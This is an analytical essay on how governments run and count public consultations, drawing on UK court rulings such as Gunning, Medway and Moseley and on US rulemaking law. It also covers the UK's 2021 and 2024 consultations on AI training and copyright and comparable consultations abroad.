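| All comments | about 2,900 | about 48,000 | 6% |
| Without form letters | about 400 | about 42,000 | 1% |

Counting template responses separately shows readers that one organisation wrote most of the supportive text. It also saves time, because officials can answer an argument once however many people send it. The EPA does something similar when it posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Separate counting also makes the totals harder to inflate, since copying a letter takes little effort.

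The main argument against separating template responses from the rest is that people who sign a letter may hold the view as firmly as those who write their own, but may have less time or less confidence in writing about policy. A trade association can also circulate a draft among its members and send one polished reply on behalf of 500 firms, which officials will treat as a weighty submission. Separating templates therefore risks discounting organised responses from individuals while accepting them from firms.

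Campaign responses and independent ones can be hard to tell apart. Marcum and Haddad, who oppose the grants rule, describe the opposition as grassroots. But scientific societies had mobilised their members and given them online tools to help write comments, so some of the individually worded replies came out of a campaign. Tran and colleagues treated comments as duplicates if their texts were more than 90% similar. One such pair came from an artist and the owner of a small animation business. Most of the wording was the same, but the artist feared for middle-class jobs and the owner for small businesses, so removing either comment would lose one of those concerns.

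Officials can address most of these objections by publishing the total both with and without templates, along with the text of each letter and the number of people who sent it, because this does not require them to give signatories less weight. The method works only as long as officials can recognise a template. The Technology Policy Institute found that form letters became harder to identify between the FCC's 2014 and 2017 consultations on net neutrality. If a campaign uses AI to reword every copy, its replies will look like the work of thousands of independent authors, while replies from a campaign that openly circulates one text will be grouped together.

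## What courts require of the options in a consultation

Officials have wide freedom in how they count replies, but judges have set firmer limits on the consultation paper, including what it must say about rejected options. The evidence in these cases also shows how officials narrowed the list of options, a process outsiders rarely see.

### The Gunning principles

The English rules come from a 1985 case about the London borough of Brent's decision to close two schools. The barrister Stephen Sedley argued that Brent had not consulted parents properly and proposed four conditions for a lawful consultation. The judge accepted them and quashed the decision. Lawyers call the conditions the Gunning principles, after the case.

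1. The public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for a proposal to allow "intelligent consideration and response".
3. It must give people adequate time to consider and respond.
4. It must conscientiously take the replies into account when it decides.

The UK Supreme Court endorsed all four Gunning criteria in *R (on the application of Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey* (2014). The judges noted that a duty to consult usually arises from a statute, a promise or an established practice. But a body that consults by choice must still do it properly, as Thornton and Edwards explain in *Power hungry*. A department that fears litigation may therefore be safer not consulting when it has the choice.

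### Gatwick and the airports consultation

In July 2002 the British government published options for airport capacity in South East England over the next 30 years. They included new runways at Heathrow and Stansted and a new airport on the Thames estuary at Cliffe, but nothing at Gatwick. A 1979 agreement with West Sussex County Council barred Gatwick's operator from building a second runway there before 2019. Alistair Darling, the transport secretary, told MPs that ministers could have asked Parliament to overturn the agreement but thought people should be able to rely on it (Hansard 2002).

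Councils in Kent and Essex, which faced airport expansion at Cliffe and Stansted, went to court with local residents over the exclusion of Gatwick from the government's consultation. In November 2002 Mr Justice Maurice Kay ruled in their favour, in a case known as Medway. Given the international importance of Cliffe's wetlands for wildlife, he found it "irrational to exclude all Gatwick options", according to KentOnline's *Court victory in Cliffe fight* (2002). The exclusion was also unfair because the claimants would lose their only real opportunity to argue for Gatwick, as later planning inquiries would take the national policy as their starting point. One MP found it ironic that judges were criticising ministers for honouring a binding agreement, but the government could have kept its view of the agreement and still let people argue against it.

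The High Court's later judgment on the same policy, *London Borough of Wandsworth & Ors v Secretary of State for Transport* (2005), describes how officials reached their list. Consultants started with about 400 possible sites for new capacity and studied some 30. Officials then appraised more than 60 options at five airports, and ministers chose 22 combinations for closer study. Ministers had decided in 2000 to consult only on the final shortlist, because publishing earlier lists would have caused anxiety and blight in many places that would never get a runway. This was a reasonable concern, but it meant nobody outside government knew Gatwick was off the list until the paper came out.

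### Nuclear power

In 2003 the government promised "the fullest public consultation" before changing its policy of not supporting new nuclear power stations. It held a twelve-week consultation during its energy review and announced in July 2006 that it now favoured building new ones. Greenpeace challenged the decision and won in February 2007.

Mr Justice Sullivan found that the consultation document looked like an issues paper. It contained no proposals and nothing of substance on the two critical questions, the cost of the power stations and the disposal of their waste. Its information on waste was seriously misleading, and nearly all the useful information emerged after the consultation had closed. People could not point out flaws in a plan they had not seen, so the government had in effect treated something close to a call for evidence as a consultation on a decision.

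Sullivan also set a high bar for later claimants. With hindsight, somebody can almost always suggest improvements to a consultation, so courts should intervene only when something has gone "clearly and radically wrong".

### Rejected alternatives

The Moseley case concerned council tax support, a discount on local tax for people with low incomes. From 2013, English councils had to design their own schemes with about 90% of the previous funding. Haringey, in north London, proposed to cover its shortfall by reducing support for working-age claimants by about a fifth. It delivered a consultation paper to all 36,000 households receiving the support. In the paper and covering letter, the council presented the reduction as a consequence of the government's cut, and the first question was whether to apply the reduction equally to all working-age recipients.

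Haringey could have covered the shortfall in its funding by raising council tax, cutting services or using some of its £76.8 million in reserves. An internal report had considered and rejected absorbing the shortfall, but the consultation paper mentioned none of these options. Yet 58% of English councils absorbed some or all of theirs.

All five Supreme Court justices found the consultation unlawful. Lord Wilson reasoned that because the council was asking some of its poorest residents to accept real hardship, fairness required it to briefly describe the other ways to cover the shortfall and why it had rejected them. Lord Reed relied on the purpose of the statute, which was to let the public take part in the decision. To do so, people needed an outline of "the realistic alternatives" and the main reasons for the council's choice.

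The lower courts had excused Haringey because the alternatives were reasonably obvious. Lord Wilson answered that the reasons for rejecting them were not obvious, and that the council had given people the impression that other options were irrelevant. The justices did not require a long discussion; Birmingham's council had done enough by telling its residents that keeping support at the old level would mean raising council tax by about 4.4%, cutting services, or both.

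The wording seems to have affected the replies. Haringey received 1,251 questionnaires and 36 letters and emails, but the court knew of only about 20 suggestions that the council should raise council tax or cut services instead. Most people who received the paper by hand stood to gain from those alternatives, so lack of interest doesn't easily explain the small number. The questionnaire left open which groups the council should protect, and the council exempted disabled people from the cut partly because of the answers.

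Later judges have read Moseley narrowly. Lord Wilson wrote that fairness "sometimes" requires a body to consult on rejected options, and *Fairness, Consultation, and the Supreme Court* (Clayton, 2015) describes how courts have relied on that word. One judge found that Trafford council acted lawfully when it consulted on its budget without asking about higher council tax or the use of reserves. Clayton represented Trafford, but other rulings from the same period also support a narrow reading.

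Shortly before Moseley, the Court of Appeal upheld a consultation with only one option. The London Metal Exchange, a market for trading metals, wanted to shorten the queues at its warehouses and consulted on a single new rule. Ten of the 33 respondents instead asked it to ban or cap rent on metal stuck in long queues, according to the UK Human Rights Blog (2014). The court held that the exchange had no duty to put forward a proposal it was unwilling to promote, as Counsel's *United Company Rusal Plc v London Metal Exchange* reports.

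The two cases are easier to reconcile if the respondents' knowledge matters. Nearly a third of those who responded to the exchange's consultation thought of the rent ban unprompted. Lord Wilson noted that local authorities can respond well to a less specific consultation paper than members of the public can, particularly those who are economically disadvantaged. On that reasoning, a government needs to explain more when it consults the public about a technical policy than when it consults the industry concerned.

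### Naming a preferred option

A government may state its preference in a consultation paper if it makes clear what the other options are. An advisory body once proposed that only two London hospitals carry out heart surgery on children. The Royal Brompton, which was not one of them, lost its legal challenge because respondents had known they could argue for including it.

The decision must still be open during the consultation, but it is hard to prove that it was not. Opponents of a third runway at Heathrow lost their claim that the transport secretary had not consulted with an open mind, as Counsel's *R on the application of Spurrier v Secretary of State for Transport* reports.

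This test does not address anchoring, which can happen even when a minister is willing to change course. Officials can satisfy Moseley with a few lines on the options they rejected and still place their favourite in the middle of the list.

### When the final rule departs from the draft

Judges also limit how far a government can depart from its proposals after consulting on them. In England, a public body must consult again if there is a "fundamental difference" between what it proposed and what it now wants to adopt. In the 2005 airports case, the judge, Sullivan, accepted that ministers could support a second runway at Stansted after their consultation. But they went too far in stating that the runway would be the "wide-spaced" option, according to Estates Gazette.

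The United States has a more developed version of this rule. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency's notice must contain the substance of its proposed rule or describe the subjects and issues involved. Courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the draft, meaning that the people affected should have been able to foresee any changes and comment on them. If they could not, the agency has to take comments again.

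In Chocolate Manufacturers Association v. Block (1985), the Department of Agriculture lost in a federal appeals court after making a change that commenters had requested. The department was revising the list of foods available through a nutrition programme for low-income mothers and young children. Its draft discussed sugar in breakfast cereals but left flavoured milk on the list, so the chocolate makers saw no reason to comment. The department then removed flavoured milk at the request of 78 commenters. The court agreed with the chocolate makers that they had not received fair warning and ordered the department to reopen the comment period.

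In Long Island Care at Home v. Coke (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the procedure behind a much larger change. The Department of Labor had proposed in 1974 to entitle home-care workers employed by certain companies to the minimum wage and overtime pay, but its final rule exempted them from both. The Court reasoned that anyone could have foreseen that the department might withdraw its proposal after considering it.

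So the size of a change matters less than whether the draft showed that the issue was open. The Department of Labor had raised the issue of company employees, and either answer was foreseeable, but the Department of Agriculture had not raised the issue of milk. The line is not always this clear. In 2005 another appeals court struck down an Environmental Protection Agency rule on monitoring pollution because the agency had proposed one interpretation and adopted the opposite.

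This rule ties the final text to the draft even if the draft anchors no one. If a comment persuades an agency to do something the draft did not foreshadow, the agency can spend months on another round of comments, risk a lawsuit or drop the idea. Agencies can keep more room by describing several alternatives in the draft, or by giving a range instead of a single threshold. But agencies add enough new provisions to their final rules to suggest that courts already leave them considerable room.

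### The European Commission's standards

The European Commission sets its own standards in its Better Regulation Guidelines, which it says are not legally binding. For major proposals, it expects officials to compare policy options with a baseline of no new EU action and to hold a twelve-week public consultation. The 2021 guidelines, quoted in *By Invitation Only* (Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues, 2026), tell officials to consult broadly and seek "a whole spectrum of views" so that particular groups do not skew the conclusions.

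The Commission departed from these standards in 2025 for Omnibus I, a package that reduced companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check for harm in their supply chains. It treated the package as urgent and gave other Commission departments less than 24 hours over a weekend to comment on the draft, according to MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025). Departments usually get ten days, or at least 48 hours under the fast-track procedure, according to GRC Report's *EU Watchdog Warns Commission on Rushed Omnibus Process*. The Commission also consulted a narrow set of outsiders and gave priority to business.

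Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, investigates complaints about EU institutions. Her *Recommendation on the European Commission's compliance with 'Better Regulation' rules* (2025) found maladministration in how the Commission prepared this package and two other urgent proposals, on migrant smuggling and farm policy. She asked the Commission to define "urgent", to record and explain its reasons for each exemption, and to clarify the minimum standards for consulting in urgent cases.

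Anjinho closed the cases in June 2026. An ombudsman cannot annul a law, and the Omnibus changes went through. The Commission is now revising its guidelines. Kergueno and colleagues, of the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, object that the revision would let a single commissioner decide on exemptions and that it sets no requirements for balance in targeted consultations, where officials choose whom to invite.

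### What changed after the English rulings

The consultations that reach court are a skewed sample. Somebody has to notice an omission and be able to pay for a lawsuit, and people who never learn that officials considered an option are unlikely to sue over its absence. The cases also can't show how often officials add options because they fear a challenge, which may be the law's largest effect. Claimants who win may get a better consultation without changing the policy.

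| Case | Policy before the ruling | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Medway | No new runway at Gatwick | Second consultation with Gatwick included; still no runway before 2019, but land reserved for one later |
| Greenpeace | Support for new nuclear power stations | Second consultation from May to October 2007; support confirmed in January 2008 |
| Moseley | Support cut by 19.8% for most working-age claimants | No second consultation ordered; scheme stayed in place |

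In *Greenpeace v. Secretary of State for Trade and Industry*, the judge declared the consultation process unlawful but did not quash the decision, according to the Climate Litigation Database. The government's trade department said the ruling was about the consultation process, not the principle of nuclear power, according to Chemistry World. In its second consultation, the government described its support as "preliminary". A group of specialists called that consultation flawed too, according to Greenpeace's *Industry insiders attack government's second nuclear consultation* (2008). The unchanged policy alone doesn't show whether the second consultation was a formality.

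The airports case comes closer to providing the missing comparison between two proposals. The government asked the public the same question twice within a year, and added Gatwick as an option the second time because of a judge's ruling. Ministers still refused to overturn the 1979 agreement, but Gatwick, which previously had no place in the plan, became the official reserve, for use after 2019 if a third runway at Heathrow could not meet environmental conditions. Adding the option seems to have partly changed the policy, although ministers may also have been wary of losing in court again.

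## The United Kingdom's two consultations on AI and copyright

The British government has consulted twice on whether AI developers should be allowed to copy protected works without a licence. The two papers, from October 2021 and December 2024, listed different options, and ministers named a preferred option only in the second. Both times the government backed a new exception to copyright and later dropped it. As of December 2026, the law on AI training has not changed since the first paper.

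A developer who copies a copyrighted work in the UK needs the right holder's permission unless an exception applies. Since 2014, an exception for text and data mining has let people copy works for automated analysis without a licence. It covers only non-commercial research, and researchers must already have lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription.

### The first consultation and the widest exception

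The first consultation ran from 29 October 2021 to 7 January 2022. According to the UK government's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property*, ministers had promised after an earlier call for views to look for ways to make protected works easier for AI developers to use. Respondents therefore had a better chance of influencing how much easier it became than of persuading ministers not to make it easier at all.

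Officials listed five options. The government could leave the exception unchanged, perhaps with clearer guidance. It could promote licensing through model contracts and codes of practice. It could extend the exception to commercial research and to databases. It could allow data mining for any purpose unless the right holder opted out, as EU law does, or allow it with no opt-out, as Japan does.

None of these options would have given right holders stronger legal control over AI training than they already had. A composer who thought the existing law was too weak could only support keeping it or ask for help with licensing.

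In other ways the paper was fairly neutral. Officials marked no option as preferred, and they wrote that an exception without an opt-out would be "the least favourable to rights holders". They also asked respondents to rank all the options and explain why. Rankings show respondents' second choices, which a government needs to know if it rejects their first.

The government received 88 written submissions from the creative, technology and pharmaceutical industries, charities, academics and lawyers. Some may not have mentioned data mining, because the paper also covered patents and computer-generated works. In June 2022 the government announced that it would allow data mining for any purpose, according to the outcome page of its *Artificial Intelligence and IP*. This was the most permissive option listed, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *UKIPO proposes new permissive exception for commercial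 text and data mining*. Right holders would still be able to charge for access to a work, but not to refuse permission to analyse it.

The government abandoned the plan after right holders criticised it, according to DLA Piper's *TDM and training AI models* (2026). In January 2023 a House of Lords committee urged ministers to pause it, and the next month a minister told MPs that it would not go ahead. Officials then tried to get AI companies and the creative industries to agree on a voluntary code, but the talks ended in early 2024 without one.

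Either the 88 submissions gave ministers a poor idea of the opposition they would face, or ministers discounted the warning. They ended up with the current law, as happens in Romer and Rosenthal's model when an agenda setter proposes more than voters will accept.

### How the 2024 paper described the options

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 consulted again from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025, with the Intellectual Property Office's *Copyright and AI* (2024). The paper kept three of the options from the first consultation, dropped two and added one that many right holders wanted.

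| Policy | 2021 list | 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the law unchanged | Yes | Option 0 |
| Promote voluntary licensing | Yes | No separate option |
| Require a licence in every case | No | Option 1 |
| Extend the research exception to commercial research | Yes | No |
| Allow data mining for any purpose, with an opt-out | Yes | Option 3, preferred |
| Allow data mining for any purpose, with no opt-out | Yes, chosen in 2022 | Option 2 |

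Ministers wrote in the foreword that the status quo "cannot continue". Officials gave option 0, which would leave the law unchanged, two paragraphs. They wrote that under it right holders would keep struggling to get paid and developers would keep facing legal risks. The government's bargaining power depended partly on whether readers believed this description.

The UK government later reported that the Independent Publishers' Guild, in its consultation response, said 39% of its members had already licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The Society of Authors complained that the consultation's options were creating uncertainty and hurting the market for licences. That is plausible, because a developer has less reason to pay for a work while ministers are proposing to let it copy that work for free.

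The paper's three objectives heavily influenced the choice between the other options. They were that right holders should control the use of their work and be able to seek payment, that developers should be able to use large volumes of online content "easily, lawfully and without infringing copyright", and that there should be more transparency about the works developers use. Requiring a licence for every work would hardly make access easy, and a broad exception would take control away from right holders. Only an exception with an opt-out offered something towards each objective.

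Officials also described the opt-out in eight paragraphs, but requiring licences and the broad exception in only four each. They wrote that requiring licences was "highly likely" to make the UK less competitive and might be of "limited value for right holders too". They wrote that the opt-out had "the potential" to meet the objectives, and they covered its drawbacks in one paragraph, mostly about uncertainty over how the EU's version worked. None of the descriptions included estimates of costs or benefits. The paper referred readers to a separate assessment for more detail, but the PDF had the placeholder "REF" instead of the reference.

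In 2024 officials gave option 3 a gentler name, an exception "which allows right holders to reserve their rights". By 2026, after ministers had dropped it, officials were calling it an exception with an opt-out. "Reserving" a right sounds like keeping something, while "opting out" sounds like having to escape from something, but a photographer would have to do the same thing under either name.

Seven of the first eight questions concerned option 3, the opt-out exception. The first question was whether respondents agreed that this option was most likely to meet the objectives, and the second was which option they preferred and why. The next six, under the heading "Our proposed approach", were all about the exception, including what should happen if a developer ignored a rights reservation.

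The first question was also hard to interpret. A novelist who opposed giving developers easy access to books could agree that option 3 best met the objectives and still reject option 3. Asking this question first may have influenced answers to the second, as in the experiments on question order, but any effect was far too small to make option 3 popular.

The paper was unclear about how much was still undecided. Officials wrote that they would use the replies to shape "how we implement our proposed approach", which suggests that they had already chosen it. Elsewhere they wrote that the government had "not settled on the precise nature" of its intervention, and they invited further views on leaving the law unchanged. They also promised not to introduce an exception without measures to make transparency and opt-outs work. An author who read only the summary could reasonably have concluded that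 the main decision had already been made.

### What the replies showed

The government received 11,520 replies, about 130 times as many as in the first round. Of these, 10,110 came through the online form and 1,410 by email. Over 3,000 drew on templates. After the consultation closed, the government promised that a person would read every reply without using AI. About 80 officials did this work, an average of roughly 144 replies each.

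The government has published two sets of results. In December 2025, DSIT counted only the online replies. In the March 2026 report, officials also counted email replies where they could identify a preference.

| Option | Online replies only | Online and email |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Require a licence in every case | 88% | 81% |
| 0: Leave the law unchanged | 7% | 10% |
| 3: Exception with an opt-out (preferred) | 3% | 3% |
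| 2: Broad exception with no opt-out | 0.5% | Lowest support, no figure given |

The difference between the columns gives a rough idea of what people who replied by email wanted. If both columns are shares of all replies, about 430 emails favoured requiring licences and about 440 favoured leaving the law unchanged. Each is around 30% of emails, give or take eight percentage points because the published figures are rounded. Among online replies, requiring licences was more than twelve times as popular as leaving the law unchanged.

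This may be because different kinds of respondents used email, such as organisations with long submissions. The format may also have mattered. People using the form had to express their views in terms of the numbered options, while those writing emails could describe a policy in their own words and leave officials to decide which option it resembled. Both groups overwhelmingly rejected the government's preferred option, so that result is the same whichever figures are used.

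The templates don't explain it either. Even if there were as many as 3,800 template replies, just under a third of the total, and all of them backed option 1, more than 70% of the remaining replies would still have backed it.

Most replies reflected the views of right holders and the creative industries, and far fewer came from the technology sector. DSIT reported that most respondents from the creative industries strongly opposed the opt-out, while most from the technology sector favoured either the opt-out or the broad exception. It gave no percentages for each sector, so readers can't work out what the result would have been with a different mix of respondents.

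### Policies that had no option of their own

Many people who chose option 1 did not want stricter copyright law. They thought that existing law already required a licence for training in the UK, but that they couldn't enforce that law without knowing which works developers had used. According to the UK government, the option's supporters mainly wanted a duty on developers to disclose those works, and few wanted to narrow the existing exceptions. More than 90% of online respondents agreed that developers should disclose the sources of their training material.

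Keeping current copyright law and adding compulsory transparency might therefore have won a large majority, but the paper did not offer that option. Officials had attached transparency to the opt-out exception and left it out of their description of option 1. They instead described option 1 as including a rule to stop firms from avoiding British licensing requirements by training abroad. Some right holders wanted this, though many of them preferred to achieve it through AI regulation rather than copyright.

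This made option 1 easier to reject. The government's main argument against it in 2026 was that a rule on models trained abroad could lead companies to withdraw them from the UK, which would harm the many British firms that build on them. That is a serious objection to the option as officials wrote it, but a much weaker one to making developers publish lists of their sources. Officials covered transparency in a separate chapter, where they proposed to develop best practice with industry and consider legislation later.

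Officials learned some of this by looking at which themes appeared together in the replies. For example, people who supported licensing often also supported transparency. DSIT explained that this showed which combinations of policies people favoured, including ones the government had not directly consulted on. Asking respondents to rank the options, as in 2021, would have been a simpler way to learn how many supporters of option 1 would have been content with the current law.

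The paper also had no option for a targeted research exception, although it did ask whether the existing exception was still suitable. A targeted exception turned out to be the alternative that respondents suggested most often. They had different versions in mind:

- The BioIndustry Association, which represents life sciences companies, argued that anyone with lawful access to information should have the same right to analyse it by machine as by reading.
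- CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, suggested letting developers use works freely during research and requiring licences and transparency once a product reached the market.
- One developer of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other firms adapt, proposed an exception for commercial research alongside the opt-out.
- Others wanted to separate AI that analyses works, such as a tool that searches medical papers, from AI that generates new works to compete with them.

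Officials included an extension of the research exception among the options in 2021 but left it out in 2024, so they had little evidence about it when they wrote the 2026 report. They described its likely effects as "only illustrative" and said they would need to define its scope and gather more evidence. The omission did not end consideration of the idea, but probably delayed it by more than a year.

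A third group of respondents objected to how officials had described foreign law. The paper cited Singapore and the United States as examples of a broad exception, but respondents pointed out that Japanese and American law contain real limits. Some right holders said they preferred American "fair use", under which courts decide case by case, to the EU's opt-out, because they expected courts to interpret fair use narrowly. But the only option that resembled fair use was option 2, which officials later analysed as an exception without a case-by-case test.

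### Parliament and the ministers' change of mind

Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a well-coordinated campaign against the proposal by high-profile right holders. Musicians released an album of recordings of empty studios and performance spaces. Its twelve track titles together read "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies", according to IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025). The album's organiser, the composer Ed Newton-Rex, had resigned from the AI company Stability AI over its claim that training on copyright works was fair use.

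The dispute also spread to the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about the use of personal and public data but gave the House of Lords an opportunity to legislate on AI. Beeban Kidron, a film director and member of the Lords, led a series of amendments to make developers disclose the works they used. The Commons, where the government had a large majority, rejected them, and the bill went back and forth between the two houses, a process known as ping-pong. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* attributes this fight to the government's stated preference.

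The Lords gave way in June 2025 in return for a promise of analysis. The Act required the government to publish a progress statement and then, by 18 March 2026, an economic impact assessment and a report on the use of copyright works in AI development. Both had to consider each of the four options from the consultation and could also consider alternatives.

Parliament had therefore written the government's list of options into law. Ministers could drop their preference, but officials still had to assess all four options, including the broad exception that almost nobody had supported. The March 2026 report follows the list closely and puts alternatives at the end of its chapter on options.

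In the second half of 2025 ministers brought the two sides together in roundtables and in four working groups with more than 50 members. On 13 January 2026 two cabinet ministers gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2026). Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, said "it was a mistake to start with a preferred model". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called it "probably the wrong approach". Kendall had taken over the technology department after the consultation closed, so the admission was less damaging to her than to Nandy, who had been culture secretary when the consultation paper came out.

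Nandy also gave a practical reason. The opt-out raised problems that ministers "had not anticipated or fully understood" before they consulted, and they had no workable version of it. Oliver Ilott, the senior official for AI in Kendall's department, gave the example of a blogger who quotes a novel in a review. If the novelist has opted out elsewhere, nothing on the blog would identify the paragraph that a developer's software should leave out.

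The same committee published its own report on 6 March 2026. It opposed any broad new exception for commercial data mining, with or without an opt-out, and recommended an approach that put licensing first, according to DLA Piper (2026).

Twelve days later the government confirmed that it no longer preferred the opt-out. It also rejected the broad exception "at this time". It declined to change copyright law for models trained abroad, the main new element of option 1, and chose to wait for the courts. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reported Kendall's statement that the government "no longer has a preferred option".

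The result was option 0 in practice, although only a tenth of respondents had chosen it and ministers had called it unsustainable. Ministers had written "We need to act now" in December 2024, but in March 2026 they wrote "We must take the time needed to get this right".

The government treated missing evidence differently on another question in the same consultation. British law protects works that a computer generates without a human author. The government kept this protection in 2022 because it had no evidence of harm, then proposed removing it in 2026 because it had no evidence of benefit. Most respondents to this question in the second consultation favoured removal for works created solely by AI, and AI had changed a great deal between the two decisions. Still, the decisions show how much can depend on which side has to provide the evidence. On AI training, the government required evidence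 from those who wanted change, and the law stayed as it was.

### From March to December 2026

The government has made little visible progress since then. In August 2026 it replied to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty of disclosure and had more than 10,000 signatures. The government repeated its March promise to look at best practice on transparency as part of a review of how creators can control their work.

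On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the Commons committee on culture and digital policy, wrote to the minister for the creative industries (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026). She asked which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright after a reorganisation of departments, and noted that the government had not said what regulatory action it would take. She also asked when the government would launch the consultation it had scheduled for the summer on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance.

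The reorganisation may have made the subject less of a priority. A trade publication reported Kanishka Narayan's appointment under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*.

The courts may settle some questions before ministers do. In November 2025 the High Court mostly rejected the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI. The court held that a model trained abroad could be an infringing copy when imported into the UK, but only if it contains copies of the works, and that Stability's model did not. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Even a win for Getty would leave some issues open, as the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* indicates.

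### Why ministers dropped the opt-out

Nandy and Kendall blamed the decision to name a preferred option. Stating a preference gave campaigners a target and made the consultation look like a request for help carrying out a decision already made. But the government named no preference in 2021 and still had to abandon its plan. In that case, right holders attacked the plan in 2022, after ministers had chosen it, rather than during the consultation.

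The government's stated preference may therefore have made existing opposition surface earlier. If so, it helped ministers, because they learned about the opposition before they had drafted a law. The two consultations are hard to compare, though. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, five months after the first decision, so far more writers and artists had a reason to pay attention by 2024. The 2022 plan was also harsher on right holders than the opt-out proposed in 2024.

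The number of hostile replies can't explain the outcome alone, since ministers would have adopted option 1 if they had simply followed the count. But the percentages helped the government's critics. The chair of the Lords committee opened the January hearing by citing the "overwhelming majority" who wanted AI companies to pay, then asked ministers to rule out a broad exception. That request would have been harder to make with a different mix of respondents, even if the arguments in the replies had been the same.

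Pressure from Parliament best explains the timing and form of the reversal. The Lords could delay the data bill but not block it indefinitely. The Act did not forbid an exception, but it required ministers to publish a comparison of their options by a fixed date, and it showed them how hard it would be to pass any later copyright bill. Ministers had already given up their preferred option two months before the deadline, so the published comparison can't have changed their minds, although the work on it may have contributed.

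Ministers also cited weak evidence. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* describes the current law's effect on the economy as "uncertain". Officials could not say how many right holders would opt out, or whether an exception would bring much AI training to the UK, since developers can train in the United States and also consider energy costs and the location of computers. These are good reasons for caution, but most of them already applied in December 2024, when ministers stated a preference anyway. Citing weak evidence is also convenient, because it lets a government retreat without telling either side that it has lost.

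Developers' doubts about the opt-out probably mattered more than the 3% figure suggests. Some in the technology sector supported the opt-out, including Google, which wanted a modified version. But several foundation model developers thought that if opting out were easy, so many right holders would do it that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI argued that it would have to check for new opt-outs before each training run. The Startup Coalition, which represents startups, backed the broad exception instead.

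Many creators feared the opposite: that opting out would be too difficult for most of them, leaving them no better off than under a broad exception. Officials could not tell which would happen. The policy would achieve little if the developers were right, and would take away much of the creators' control if the creators were right. A compromise can survive opposition from one side if the other strongly supports it, but here even the intended beneficiaries were divided.

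This can't be the whole explanation, because in 2022 the government chose the kind of exception that large developers later said they wanted, and still had to drop it. The two rounds suggest that right holders' opposition to unlicensed commercial training was enough to stop an exception, whether or not it included an opt-out or was the government's stated preference. Developers' doubts then made the opt-out less worth defending. Two cases are too few to be confident about this, particularly as both involved an unusually well-organised group that the law already favoured.

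Government papers from 2025 could show which concern mattered more. The order of events alone won't settle this, because the Lords first defeated the government over AI and copyright in January 2025, while the consultation was still open. If officials' advice to ministers that year focused on developers' objections and technical difficulties, those problems probably influenced the retreat. If it focused on the votes in Parliament, the practical problems look more like justifications for a retreat ministers already needed to make.

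## Copyright consultations in other countries

Several other governments have asked whether AI developers should need permission to train on copyright works, or at least pay for them. American officials asked open questions, while Indian officials published a single detailed model. The Australian government ruled out one option before it listed the others. The opt-out that British ministers proposed and then dropped is already law in the European Union. An older Canadian consultation, on a different copyright dispute, has already ended in an Act.

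### Open questions in the United States

In August 2023 the US Copyright Office, which advises Congress, published 34 questions about AI. It did not list options or state a preference. It posed the central policy choice as a two-sided question, the form that Schuman and Presser recommended: should right holders have to consent before their work is used, or should they have a way to object?

The office also asked about two kinds of licence that come up in other countries. Under a statutory or compulsory licence, right holders cannot refuse permission but are entitled to payment. Under extended collective licensing, an organisation that represents many right holders in a field can also license the works of people who never joined it, though they usually have the right to opt out.

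The US Copyright Office received more than 10,000 comments and published its conclusions on training in May 2025. It thought that some training would count as fair use and some would not, depending on what the model was for and whether its output competed with the original works. It advised Congress to let the licensing market develop, and to consider extended collective licensing only where that market failed. It also objected to opt-outs because it thought that uses covered by copyright should require consent.

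The US Copyright Office took a firm position in its report without announcing one in advance, but it cannot change the law. President Trump dismissed the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report appeared. The following month, two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies on training itself but disagreed about how much weight to give harm to the book market.

### Canada and digital locks

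A digital lock is a technical barrier to copying, such as the encryption on a DVD. Canadians disagreed over whether breaking a digital lock should be illegal in almost every case or only when done to infringe copyright. The government had introduced a bill with the wider ban in 2008, but it lapsed when an election was called.

Ministers then consulted from July to September 2009. They asked five broad questions about modernising copyright, offered no options and stated no preference. They received more than 8,000 submissions. Michael Geist, a law professor who had campaigned against the 2008 bill, counted thousands that opposed a wide ban and only a few dozen that supported one. Richard Owens, a lawyer who criticised the consultation, pointed out that a large share of the submissions were copies of one form letter.

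The next bill, in June 2010, kept the wide ban on breaking digital locks but lapsed with the 2011 election. The government reintroduced it, and Parliament passed it as the Copyright Modernization Act in 2012. Apart from narrow exceptions such as security research, Canadians may not break a lock even to make a copy that the law otherwise allows. Other parts of the Act were closer to what individuals had asked for. It set much lower damages for non-commercial infringement and let people use works for parody. It also let them record television programmes to watch later, unless they had to break a lock to do it.

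Most respondents could guess what ministers wanted because they had seen the 2008 bill. In 2009, the United States also put Canada on its priority watch list for weak copyright protection. The rule may have stayed the same despite hostile replies because the old bill acted as an anchor, but the trade pressure makes it more likely that ministers had largely decided before the consultation.

### Australia's question and refusal

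In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's independent research and advisory body, published an interim report on data and digital technology. The law firm MinterEllison summarised the report's three options as no policy change, measures to make licensing easier, and a new exception for text and data mining. According to Copyright Agency's *PC Interim Report on Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025), the commission made no recommendation about copyright. It asked whether Australia should introduce an exception and, if so, with what conditions.

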